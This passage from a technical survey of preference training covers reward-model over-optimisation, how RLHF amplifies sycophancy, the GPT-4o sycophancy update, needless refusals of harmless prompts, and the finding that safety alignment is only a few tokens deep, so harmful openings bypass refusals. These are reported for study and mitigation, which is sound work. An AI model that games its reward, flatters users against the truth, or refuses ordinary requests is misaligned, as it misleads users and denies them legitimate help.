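The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. Whatever the values of a and b, the formulas imply that the gain falls back to zero at 4 times the peak's divergence for best-of-n and 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

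Larger reward models reached higher peak gold scores. In reinforcement learning, *a* hardly depended on the reward model's size, but *b* shrank steadily as size increased, so larger models mainly delayed the decline. More data also helped, although less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not improve it.

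A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but quality peaked at almost the same divergence for both. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same quality, so the safe level of divergence differs between the two methods.

Random noise in the scores can't explain the decline. If a score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the quality, each extra point of score brings half a point of quality on average, so quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, where its score becomes a less and less reliable measure of quality.

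The gold model only imitated human labellers. The experiment measures the gap between a reward model and its labels, but doesn't test how well those labels reflect what people actually want.

### How far a given dataset can take a policy

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a divergence budget of K, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

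√( min( ln M, K ) )

If the divergence budget K is much smaller than ln M, the policy misses some of the available gain, and if K is much larger, the policy risks exploiting the reward model's errors. The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M, so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of divergence.

The limit follows from treating each answer's quality as a random draw from a bell curve. M comparisons can provide information about at most 2M answers, so the best policy can do no better than pick the highest of those draws. That highest value grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws.

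To test the rule, they used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, ln M explained 99.0%, and M itself explained 57.1%. The results therefore support the logarithm much more strongly than the square root. They selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model instead of training a policy. Reinforcement learning uses divergence less efficiently than these methods, so the budget is a guide to how K should grow, but not to its value in a PPO run.

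### Two reward models from separate halves of the data

A developer without a gold model can use a cheaper test from Anthropic. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They trained policies against the first model and used the second only to score the results. The two models gave similar scores early in training, but the second eventually gave lower scores than the first. By then, the policy was exploiting errors specific to the first reward model. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

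Bai and colleagues call the test inconclusive because it can miss errors that both models share. If labellers in both halves favour flattery, both scores will rise as the policy becomes more flattering. The test also halves the data available to the reward model used in training, although a developer could run it once to find a reasonable stopping point and then retrain on all the data.

### The same pattern without a reward model

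DPO has no separate score to exploit, but a model can still be trained on it for too long. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and a third method, SLiC, each with seven values of beta. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

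Win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model, and Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fit them well. With a small beta, most runs peaked after only a quarter of a pass over the data. The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO hardly deteriorated. But Zephyr's chat scores were best after three full passes of DPO, so the right stopping point varies a lot between tasks and models.

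The explanation for DPO differs slightly from the one for RLHF. As the previous section described, many different policies can minimise DPO's loss, including some that mostly give answers no labeller has seen.

Training statistics did not show the decline. For models of the same size, neither the loss nor the share of pairs the policy ranked correctly was clearly related to the win rate.

### How a small bias in labels becomes a large one in behaviour

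In the experiments above, the learned score was wrong even though the labels were correct. Optimisation can also amplify a bias in the labels. Sycophancy, or favouring agreement with users over accuracy, is the best-studied case. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the size of the effect from the exact solution of the RLHF objective.

Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the belief and 0 if it doesn't. Shapira and colleagues use the inverse of this reference's beta. Converted, their result is:

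change in the rate of agreement = Cov( A, exp(r/β) ) / Z

The covariance is over the reference model's answers, and Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the same answers. Training makes agreement more common exactly when the reference model's agreeing answers tend to have higher values of exp(r/β) than its other answers.

Suppose 30% of the reference model's answers agree with the false belief, and agreement adds one point to the reward. With beta at 1, the covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × (2.72 − 1) = 0.36 and Z is 0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7 = 1.52. The rate of agreement therefore rises by 0.36 / 1.52 = 0.24, from 30% to about 54%.

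One extra point corresponds to 73% of labellers preferring the agreeable answer. Because a low beta exaggerates small majorities, much smaller biases also matter:

| Labellers who prefer the agreeable answer | Extra reward | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 34% | 39% | 76% |
| 73% | 1.00 | 54% | 76% | above 99.9% |

These are the rates of agreement at the exact optimum, which real training only approaches. At that optimum, a 55% to 45% split among labellers is enough to raise the model's rate of agreement with the false belief from 30% to 76%.

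A model confident in its own knowledge is almost immune only when optimisation is weak. Shapira and colleagues suggest that such a model is protected because it nearly always corrects the user, which makes the covariance between agreement and reward tiny. But if 1% of answers agree with the user and agreement earns one point of reward, the rate of agreement rises to 2.7% with beta at 1 and to 99.6% with beta at 0.1.

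The direction of the change can also depend on beta. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 90% of corrections score 0 and 10% are excellent and score 5. Agreeing answers score higher on average (1 against 0.5), so training with a beta of 10 makes agreement slightly more common. With a beta of 1, training makes the excellent corrections so much more common that agreement becomes rarer. A developer predicting the effect of training should therefore compare the highest-scoring answers of each kind as well as the averages.

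#### Measuring the bias in real reward models

The researchers tested how often reward models favour agreement with the user, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model with "Are you sure?" For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that supported the user and 64 factual ones. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, scored the answers. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The share was similar for all three models, although the largest had more than 15 times as many parameters as the smallest.

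In best-of-n sampling with a separate model, increasing n made the selected answers more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. The same model was also more sycophantic after PPO training than before it.

The 30–40% figure may partly reflect style. The researchers used different instructions to produce the two sets of answers and did not control for length or emotional tone, so some reward models may have favoured an encouraging manner rather than agreement. The best-of-n result is stronger evidence because the earlier scores correctly predicted which way a different model's behaviour would shift.

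#### A penalty for agreement

The proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief:

penalty = β × ln( m₁ / m₀ )

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the average over its other answers. If m₁ is smaller than m₀, there is no penalty. In the first example the penalty is 1, which cancels the extra point and returns the rate to 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is the closest to the ordinary RLHF solution among all policies no more sycophantic than the reference model.

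The correction only stops training from making sycophancy worse, so the original 30% remains. It also requires software that recognises false beliefs and answers that endorse them, and a policy may learn to exploit that software's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling by subtracting a similar signal.

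### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known public case of this failure is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account. As well as flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

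OpenAI trained its models with reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably added to the sycophancy.

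Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its changed tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but it had not specifically told its testers to look for it, and none of the pre-release tests measured it. The company chose the good test and trial results over the expert testers' impressions and released the update.

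The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could tell that something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) to limit the harm. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

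OpenAI then announced several changes:

- Problems with behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, can now block a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative and user trials look good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process.
- Hands-on testing carries more weight in the final decision.
- Some users may be able to try updates early and comment on them.
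- OpenAI will announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removed one change at a time, so the thumbs-up signal's contribution to GPT-4o's sycophancy is unknown. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who worked on InstructGPT, called any use of thumbs-up data risky, according to *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*.

This failure differs from the one Gao and colleagues measured. Users in the trial liked the answers, so even a perfect prediction of their ratings would have rewarded the same behaviour. The ratings reflected what people liked when they read an answer, but OpenAI wanted a model that served them well over time.

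### Longer answers and needless refusals

Length is an easy feature for a policy to exploit, because labellers and AI judges both tend to favour longer answers and any model can write more. Rafailov and colleagues cite earlier work in which answers kept getting longer throughout DPO training, even after their win rate stopped improving. In their own experiments, length explained more of the implicit reward in the smallest model than in the larger ones, and more when a large beta kept the policy close to the reference model. They hypothesise that a model with little capacity, or one kept close to the reference model, relies on the simplest feature that separates preferred answers from rejected ones.

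Safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests. The early Anthropic models that recommended therapy to mildly unhappy users are one example. Bai and colleagues traced the problem by looking at rewards on harmful and ordinary prompts separately. The policy's scores on harmful prompts were near the top of the range in the comparison data, while its scores on ordinary prompts were well within that range. Harmlessness was easier to learn because a flat refusal was usually enough for a high score. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests partly solved the problem.

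Meta saw a similar effect with Llama 2. It wrote a set of harmless prompts containing alarming words, and the share that the model wrongly refused rose from 15% to 27% as Meta added safety data. On ordinary requests, wrong refusals stayed at or below about 0.05%, so a test using only those requests would have missed the problem almost entirely.

### What the remedies achieve

A stronger KL penalty limits the damage but may not improve the best result. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, regardless of the penalty. The penalty made training settle earlier, much like stopping the run by hand, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. A penalty can also be too small to have much effect. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used a weight of 0.001, so even a divergence of 100 lowered the reward by only 0.1 points, and they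 thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

Early stopping works if the developer can tell when answer quality peaks. Neither the reward nor DPO's loss can show this, so stopping early requires regular human ratings or another independent measure of quality. Saving frequent checkpoints takes little work by comparison and lets the developer return to the best one afterwards.

Reward-model ensembles address the errors directly. The developer trains several reward models and gives the policy the lowest of their scores, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. An answer that exploits one model's error then scores poorly unless the others make the same error. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), ensembles almost always did better than a single model. With best-of-n sampling, the lowest score and the penalised average both prevented over-optimisation, even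 when 25% of the labels were wrong, but a plain average did not. With PPO, these two methods also needed a small KL penalty to eliminate over-optimisation, so ensembles and the KL penalty work better together.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduced the computation an ensemble needs by putting three output layers on one shared reward model, which performed about as well as three separate models. But every member of an ensemble learns from the same labellers, so if most labellers prefer flattery, the lowest score will favour flattery too.

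Length correction removes only one of the known biases. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO, quality still rose and then fell, and the corrected version did worse than ordinary DPO when the policy stayed close to the reference model. SamPO, which also corrects for length, did better in the earlier comparison of DPO variants, so length correction is worth trying, but it doesn't replace a stopping rule.

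The strongest evidence from real people supports collecting fresh labels. Bai and colleagues trained one policy on about 44,000 comparisons of early models' answers, and another on a dataset of the same size in which two-thirds of the comparisons used better answers, including some generated by policies already trained with RLHF. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

Gao and colleagues' formula implies that covering the same distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, would increase quality by roughly b × d × ln k. In the table's example, two rounds instead of one would raise the quality at a divergence of 20 from 1.79 to about 3.0. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, which is probably too optimistic. In the simulations in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), over-optimisation shrank with each round, but the improvement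 levelled off after about three rounds and never eliminated the problem. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust approach, although it left the policy less room to improve.

Fresh labels don't help when the labels reward the wrong thing. The thumbs-up ratings in the GPT-4o update came from current users, and more ratings would only have made the reward model better at predicting what users liked in the moment.

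### When to stop a run

A rising reward is no reason to continue. Any of these signs is a reason to pause training and compare the current policy with earlier checkpoints:

- People prefer an earlier checkpoint's answers. With 400 comparisons, chance moves the win rate by about 2.5 points, so a rate below 45% for the newer checkpoint is clear evidence of decline.
- A reward model trained on separate data gives flat or falling scores while the training reward rises.
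- The members of a reward-model ensemble increasingly disagree about the policy's answers.
- The average reward moves above nearly all the scores in the comparison data, so the reward model is judging answers of a kind it has rarely seen.
- Answers get longer or more repetitive without better human ratings.
- The model refuses more harmless prompts that contain alarming words.
- It agrees with false beliefs more often than the reference model does, on a fixed set of prompts where the user is wrong.

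The last two require special prompts, because ordinary requests rarely reveal either fault. Developers should also treat repeated complaints from experienced testers as a reason to pause, even when every measurement looks good. They should then build a test for whatever the testers noticed.

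## Measuring how the model differs from its pretrained version

Anyone with both a base model and its tuned version can compare their token choices, the variety of their answers, their internal states and their test scores. These comparisons measure the combined effect of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference training. To isolate the effect of preference training, a developer has to compare the tuned model with the SFT model instead, and much of the published research does not do this.

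### Where the two models choose different tokens

The simplest test comes from Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*:

1. The tuned model answers a prompt, always picking its most likely token.
2. At each position, the base model reads the prompt and the answer so far, and ranks the possible next tokens.
3. The position counts as unshifted if the tuned model's token is the base model's first choice, marginal if it is the second or third, and shifted if it is lower.

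On 1,000 prompts, the pretrained Llama 2 7B ranked the token its chat version chose first at 77.7% of positions and in the top three at 92.2%. The shifted tokens mostly concerned style and safety. Some opened an answer politely ("Thank", "Hello"), some introduced a list ("Here", "including") and others began a caveat or refusal ("However", "sorry", "cannot"). Factual words, such as "Chihuahua" and the breed's weight and length in one answer, mostly did not shift. The two models also differed less as an answer went on.

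Meta trained the chat model with SFT and RLHF. Two other models, trained only with SFT, had similarly few shifted positions and many of the same shifted tokens. The test therefore mostly detects the change from a text predictor to an assistant, which SFT alone can produce.

Later studies repeated the test after other kinds of training. *ADEPT* (2025) applied it to models after continued pretraining, which is meant to add knowledge. *The Imitation Game* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) applied it to models trained with either SFT or GRPO on reasoning problems built from computer programs.

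| Source | Training between the two models | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | SFT and RLHF | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| *ADEPT* | Continued pretraining | 91.5% | 7.3% | 1.2% |
| *The Imitation Game* | SFT | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| | GRPO | 95.1% | 4.7% | 0.2% |

A model with a high unshifted share may still have learned a lot. Continued pretraining shifted fewer tokens than chat training. In *The Imitation Game*, GRPO shifted far fewer tokens than SFT, yet it raised Qwen3-4B's average maths score by 4.8 points, compared with 0.8 for SFT.

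One reason is that ranks hide changes in probability. A token that goes from 51% to 99% counts as unshifted because it ranks first both times. Another is that the base model's predictions are conditioned on the tuned model's words at every step. Once an answer has begun with "Thank you for asking! The", those words have largely determined that it will be polite. If the base model gives 92 tokens of a 100-token answer a probability of 90% each and the other eight 1% each, the 92 tokens make the whole answer about 16,000 times less likely, while the eight make it 10¹⁶ times less likely.

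### Swapping a few tokens

A developer can test how much the shifted tokens matter by swapping them. Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team did this in *Sparse but Critical* (2026), using Qwen2.5-32B and two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The base model's token probabilities were almost identical to those of the weaker version, SimpleRL, at more than 98% of positions, and to those of the stronger version, DAPO, at 83%.

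The base model then wrote solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a maths competition. Wherever the two models' probabilities differed strongly, the next token came from the trained model instead. Swapping in about 38 of SimpleRL's tokens per solution, or 4% of the total, raised the base model's accuracy from 8% to SimpleRL's level of 25%. Matching DAPO's 44% took about 280 tokens, or 8% of the total. In the reverse swap, about 29 base-model tokens per solution cut SimpleRL's accuracy back to 8%. Most of the swapped tokens looked reasonable to a human reader, but they changed how the solution proceeded.

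Even where the probabilities differed strongly, the trained model's top-ranked token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. Training had mainly raised the probability of tokens that were already likely under the base model. Preference training may have a different effect, but the same swap works on any two models with the same vocabulary.

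### What a prompt can do without training

If the base model can already behave like an assistant, a good prompt should bring that behaviour out. Lin and colleagues wrote a prompt of about 1,000 tokens, called URIAL, with general instructions and three example answers in the style of a chat assistant. They used GPT-4 and ChatGPT to score the model's answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety.

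| Model | Base model, simple prompt | Base model with URIAL | Official tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (SFT and RLHF) |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (SFT and RLHF) |

The style of the examples was crucial, as Llama 2 7B scored only 3.18 when they were plainly written. The prompt also avoided some side effects of training. Llama 2 70B's chat version refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery, while the prompted base model balanced helpfulness and caution better.

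These scores favour URIAL somewhat, because several of the qualities depend heavily on style and URIAL's examples were written to display that style. Lin and colleagues say that further training may still be necessary for coding, maths and agents. The result shows that a pretrained model can reproduce much of a chat model's manner without further training, at least in single answers to ordinary requests.

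### How much variety remains

Measuring the variety of a model's outputs requires many samples, because token ranks reveal little about it. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) used versions of Llama 7B trained with SFT and with RLHF to sample 16 summaries for each of 500 Reddit posts. They measured how many different word sequences the summaries contained, how similar their meanings were, and how often they contradicted each other.

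The RLHF model's summaries of a single post varied much less in wording and meaning than the SFT model's, but the gap was much smaller across different posts. The rate of contradictions hardly differed, so the RLHF model mainly lost different ways of summarising the same post. However, its summaries were better, including those of news articles, which it had not trained on.

Choosing the best of 16 SFT samples with the same reward model did not reduce variety across posts, so the reward model alone doesn't explain that loss. A stronger KL penalty lowered both quality and the variety of outputs for a single post. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference between SFT and RLHF in models trained to follow general instructions, possibly because their measures work poorly on long answers.

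Later work also suggests that the preference stage reduces the variety of a model's answers. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After training, for 40–79% of TruthfulQA questions, all the sampled answers had essentially the same meaning. SFT's effect is less consistent. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), it made answers more or less varied depending on the model and the data.

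#### Labellers prefer familiar text

Part of the loss comes from the labels. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined 6,874 pairs of answers that labellers had rated equally correct. The labellers tended to give the higher helpfulness rating to the answer that a base model assigned a higher probability. The pattern held with two different base models.

The exact solution of the RLHF objective shows what this preference does. Suppose the reward is an answer's true quality plus a bonus for familiarity, α × ln π_ref(y | x). The best policy is then proportional to

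π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp( true quality / β )

Equally good answers have the same second factor, so only the power changes their relative probabilities. For example, three equally good jokes might have reference probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.1, the power is 6 and the probabilities become 95%, 4% and 0.4%. Without the bonus, they would not change. A perfect reward model would not prevent this, because it would reproduce the labellers' taste.

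AI judges may also prefer predictable text. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that they favor text they find easy to predict. The paper itself finds that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes how strongly the model prefers predictable text when it acts as a judge.

Changing the prompt can recover much of the variety that a model loses in fine-tuning. *Verbalized Sampling* found that asking for five answers with their probabilities, instead of one answer, made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety. For jokes, most of the gain came from asking for several at once. On a four-point scale, people rated the variety of jokes at 1.83 with an ordinary prompt, 2.93 with a request for a list and 3.01 with a request for a list with probabilities.

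#### Counting plausible continuations

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure variety directly from token probabilities. Their branching factor is

B = exp( average entropy per token )

where the entropy at one position is −Σ p ln p, summed over the possible next tokens. If four tokens are equally likely at every position, B is 4. If one token has a probability of 90% and another 10%, B is 1.4. The branching factor is therefore the effective number of plausible next tokens.

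In the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, the tuned models' branching factors were two to five times lower than the base models'. At the start of an answer, the branching factor could drop from 12 to 1.2. If those values held for ten tokens, the effective number of openings would fall from about 62 billion to about six. The lower branching factor also explains why changing the sampling settings has little effect on tuned models, since few alternatives remain.

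When Yang and colleagues gave a base model a short opening in the style of a tuned model, its branching factor fell quickly too. They conclude that training mostly steers the model toward a narrow range of continuations it could already produce. However, the branching factor does not separate the effects of SFT from those of preference training, and it does not measure the quality of the remaining answers. A base model's high branching factor also partly reflects continuations that no user would want.

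#### When the loss matters

Less variety is harmless, and often useful, when a question has one right answer. It hurts stories, brainstorming, simulated survey responses and tests that need many different attacks. It also weakens any method that samples several answers and compares them, including best-of-n sampling and generating new preference pairs for further rounds of DPO.

*Verbalized Sampling* tested synthetic training data by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on 1,000 maths questions written by GPT-4.1. The model's average score on three maths tests fell from 40.7 to 34.5 when the questions had been requested one at a time, but rose to 45.5 when they had been requested in groups of five along with their probabilities.

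### What changes inside the network

Similar behaviour can come from different internal changes. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Lee and colleagues found directions in GPT-2 Medium's internal layers that made toxic words more likely, then trained the model with DPO to avoid toxic text. The model wrote much less toxic text afterwards, but the toxic directions had barely changed. Small changes elsewhere in the network had shifted its internal states so that they activated these directions less often. When the researchers made a handful of the directions easier to activate, the model produced toxic text again.

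*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2025) examined four models, including GPT-2 Medium and Llama 3.1 8B, and found that reduced activation of the toxic neurons accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. The rest came from small shifts spread over many other neurons, so finding one feature intact does not reveal how the behaviour changed.

The difference is also small when measured by the number of weights that changed. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025), Mukherjee and colleagues compared models before and after training with several methods, including PPO and DPO. They found that 5% to 30% of the weights had changed noticeably, although the changes were spread through nearly all parts of the network.

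Rounding may explain some of this. Developers often store weights in a 16-bit format in which a weight near 0.02 can only move in steps of about 0.0001. At Zephyr's peak learning rate, such a weight would need roughly 120 updates in the same direction to move to the next step. Smaller changes disappear when the developer saves the model. The count also does not measure importance, since a small change to the right weights can greatly alter behaviour.

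#### Information that the answer does not use

A model can also represent something correctly and still answer wrongly. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested this by asking six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states, separated the two kinds of text well. The models' answers did not, and the models often rated human texts as more AI-like than AI texts.

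In the study, post-training made the answers worse on average, lowering d′ by 0.34. d′ is the distance between a judge's average ratings of the two kinds of text, in standard deviations, and a value of zero means the judge cannot tell them apart. In the two models with a saved version from each stage, the drop happened during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so it is not evidence about preference training.

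Laubrock located the change by combining the lower layers of one version with the upper layers of another, and by copying internal states between versions. The weights responsible for the change were in the early layers. From the middle of the network onwards, copying the states at the question that followed the text transferred the change, but copying the states at the text did not. So training had mostly altered how the model used its information about the text to answer.

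Post-training had the opposite effect on questions about whether negated statements were true. The probes were nearly perfect in every model, but several base models' answers did not reflect the information the probes detected until after post-training. The direction of such a change can depend on the training data. Adding 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to the fine-tuning data improved authorship judgements on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but reversed them on chat messages.

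Probes show that information is present in the internal states, but not that the model uses it.

### What the preference stage does to test scores

Test scores show whether these changes improve the model. The SFT model is again the right baseline, because SFT itself can lower scores. Lin and colleagues cite a case in which it cut Llama 13B's general knowledge score from 42.5 to 30.3. A later gain from preference training could partly be a recovery from such a loss.

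Tülu 3 has public scores for each stage. As an earlier section described, DPO improved the 8-billion-parameter model's competition maths, instruction following and chat answers but not its recall of facts. Its other scores were more mixed:

| Test | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 76.2 | 84.3 |
| Varied reasoning puzzles (BBH) | 67.9 | 65.8 |
| Programming (HumanEval, ten attempts) | 86.2 | 83.9 |
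| Safety tests | 93.1 | 87.2 |

A problem counts as solved if any of ten programs works, so varied attempts raise the programming score. A model that writes ten similar programs can score lower even if each program is slightly more likely to be right. The safety score fell more than any other in the table, but a developer who looked only at the average would have missed this.

### Reweighting or something new

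There is strong evidence that preference training changes style by reweighting responses the base model could already produce. The base model usually ranks the tuned model's tokens near the top, and prompting it can produce much of the same style. Asking the tuned model for several answers also recovers much of the lost variety. There is little evidence that preference training adds knowledge.

Skill is harder to classify. The swapping experiment suggests that even large gains in maths can come from promoting tokens that were already likely, but it tested training with verifiable rewards rather than human preferences. The distinction can also be blurred, as with Laubrock's negated statements, where the base models already represented whether a statement was true but training changed how the network used that information.

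Sampling repeatedly from the SFT model tests more directly whether a skill is new. If the SFT model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, it has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, so the skill was already there. If the SFT model fails 1,000 times and the tuned model usually succeeds, "reweighting" no longer usefully describes the change, although the SFT model could still have a success rate of up to about 0.3%.

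## Testing whether the change reaches past the first words of an answer

Preference training can change how an answer begins while leaving the rest of the model's behaviour largely unchanged. Researchers have measured this mainly with refusals of harmful requests, because a refusal is easy to recognise and is the right behaviour at every point in the answer. If the training affects more than the first words, the model should still stop when it is partway through a harmful answer.

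### Divergence at each position

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the base models Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their chat versions:

1. They took 330 harmful requests from a standard safety test, each with a harmful answer that another model had written.
2. At each position k, both models read the request and the answer's first k − 1 tokens.
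3. They computed the KL divergence between the two models' probabilities for the next token, then averaged it over all the answers.

Suppose the base model opens with a refusal 30% of the time and the chat model 99% of the time. If we count only two outcomes, refusing and not refusing, the divergence at the first position is 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.3) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.7) = 1.14. If the base model breaks off to refuse at the twentieth token 1% of the time and the chat model 3% of the time, the divergence there is only 0.013.

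In both families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 to 0.5. Even the remaining 0.5 may have little to do with safety, since chat training also changes formatting and tone. The token-shift analysis in the previous section showed a similar decline in ordinary answers.

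### A base model with a refusal for an opening

Qi and colleagues also gave the base models the first words of a refusal and let them continue. The table shows how often the complete answer was harmful.

| Model and opening | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no opening supplied | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| Base model, "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| Base model, "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |
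| Chat model, no opening supplied | 0% | 2.1% |

With the longer opening, the base models were about as safe as the chat models. A refusal in ordinary text normally continues as a refusal, so the base models had already learned how to continue one during pretraining. The chat models began about 96% of their answers with one of a few stock refusal phrases.

A model that has learned only to open with a refusal can pass an ordinary safety test. Suppose it fails to refuse at the start once in 1,000 requests, and half of those answers are harmful. A test with 330 requests would probably produce no harmful answers. But little prevents a harmful answer once the model has begun without a refusal. Qi and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B Chat went on to give a harmful answer 42% of the time when the first five tokens of one were already in place.

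### Why training stops at the opening

Qi and colleagues point out that neither supervised fine-tuning nor RLHF normally trains the model to recover from a harmful beginning. People who write demonstrations refuse from the first word. In RLHF, the reward model scores the policy's own answers, and once these all open with a refusal, there are no harmful beginnings left to penalise. The KL penalty is computed on the same answers, so it has almost no influence on what the model would do after a harmful beginning.

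Even a policy that did start some answers harmfully might learn little from them. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, proves that the training gradient vanishes at positions after the answer's harmfulness has been decided. In PPO, if an answer will count as harmful whatever comes next, every possible next token has the same expected reward and an advantage of zero, so the model can learn to stop only if stopping earns a higher reward.

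Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, attribute the smaller change in later words to the base model's tendency to stay consistent with earlier text. Once an answer has begun as a refusal, the base model already gives the rest of a refusal high probability. With the usual loss of −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct token, the gradient for that token's score has size 1 − p. If the base model gives a refusal's first word a probability of 5% and a later word 95%, the gradient sizes are 0.95 and 0.05, so the first word's gradient is 19 times as large. The same applies to the harmful answer that DPO makes less likely, because the base model also gives its later words high probability once it has begun. They prove that if later tokens are nearly certain, a limited amount of SFT or DPO leaves the model's predictions at later positions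 close to the base model's.

Their measurements support a weaker claim, that the training signal shrinks after the first few positions but doesn't vanish. In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after those positions, in both refusals and harmful answers. But the researchers describe probabilities of around 0.5 as high for ordinary language, and at 0.5 the gradient is still half its maximum.

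Bach and colleagues instead attribute the effect to a token's position. Every later prediction depends on the early tokens, so the parameters that shape those early tokens receive gradients from many terms of the loss, whereas a late token contributes only to its own term. They argue that the long text before a late token also dilutes its signal.

### Position or predictability

These two accounts predict different results when a surprising token appears late in a training answer. The model should learn that token poorly if position is the problem, but if predictability is the problem, the token should produce a large gradient wherever it appears.

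A refusal that interrupts a harmful answer is unexpected given the text before it. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on refusals that began up to 100 tokens into an answer, and the model learned to produce them well from 256 harmful requests. This favours the consistency account. Position could still have a smaller effect, since the model switched to a refusal slightly less reliably after longer harmful beginnings.

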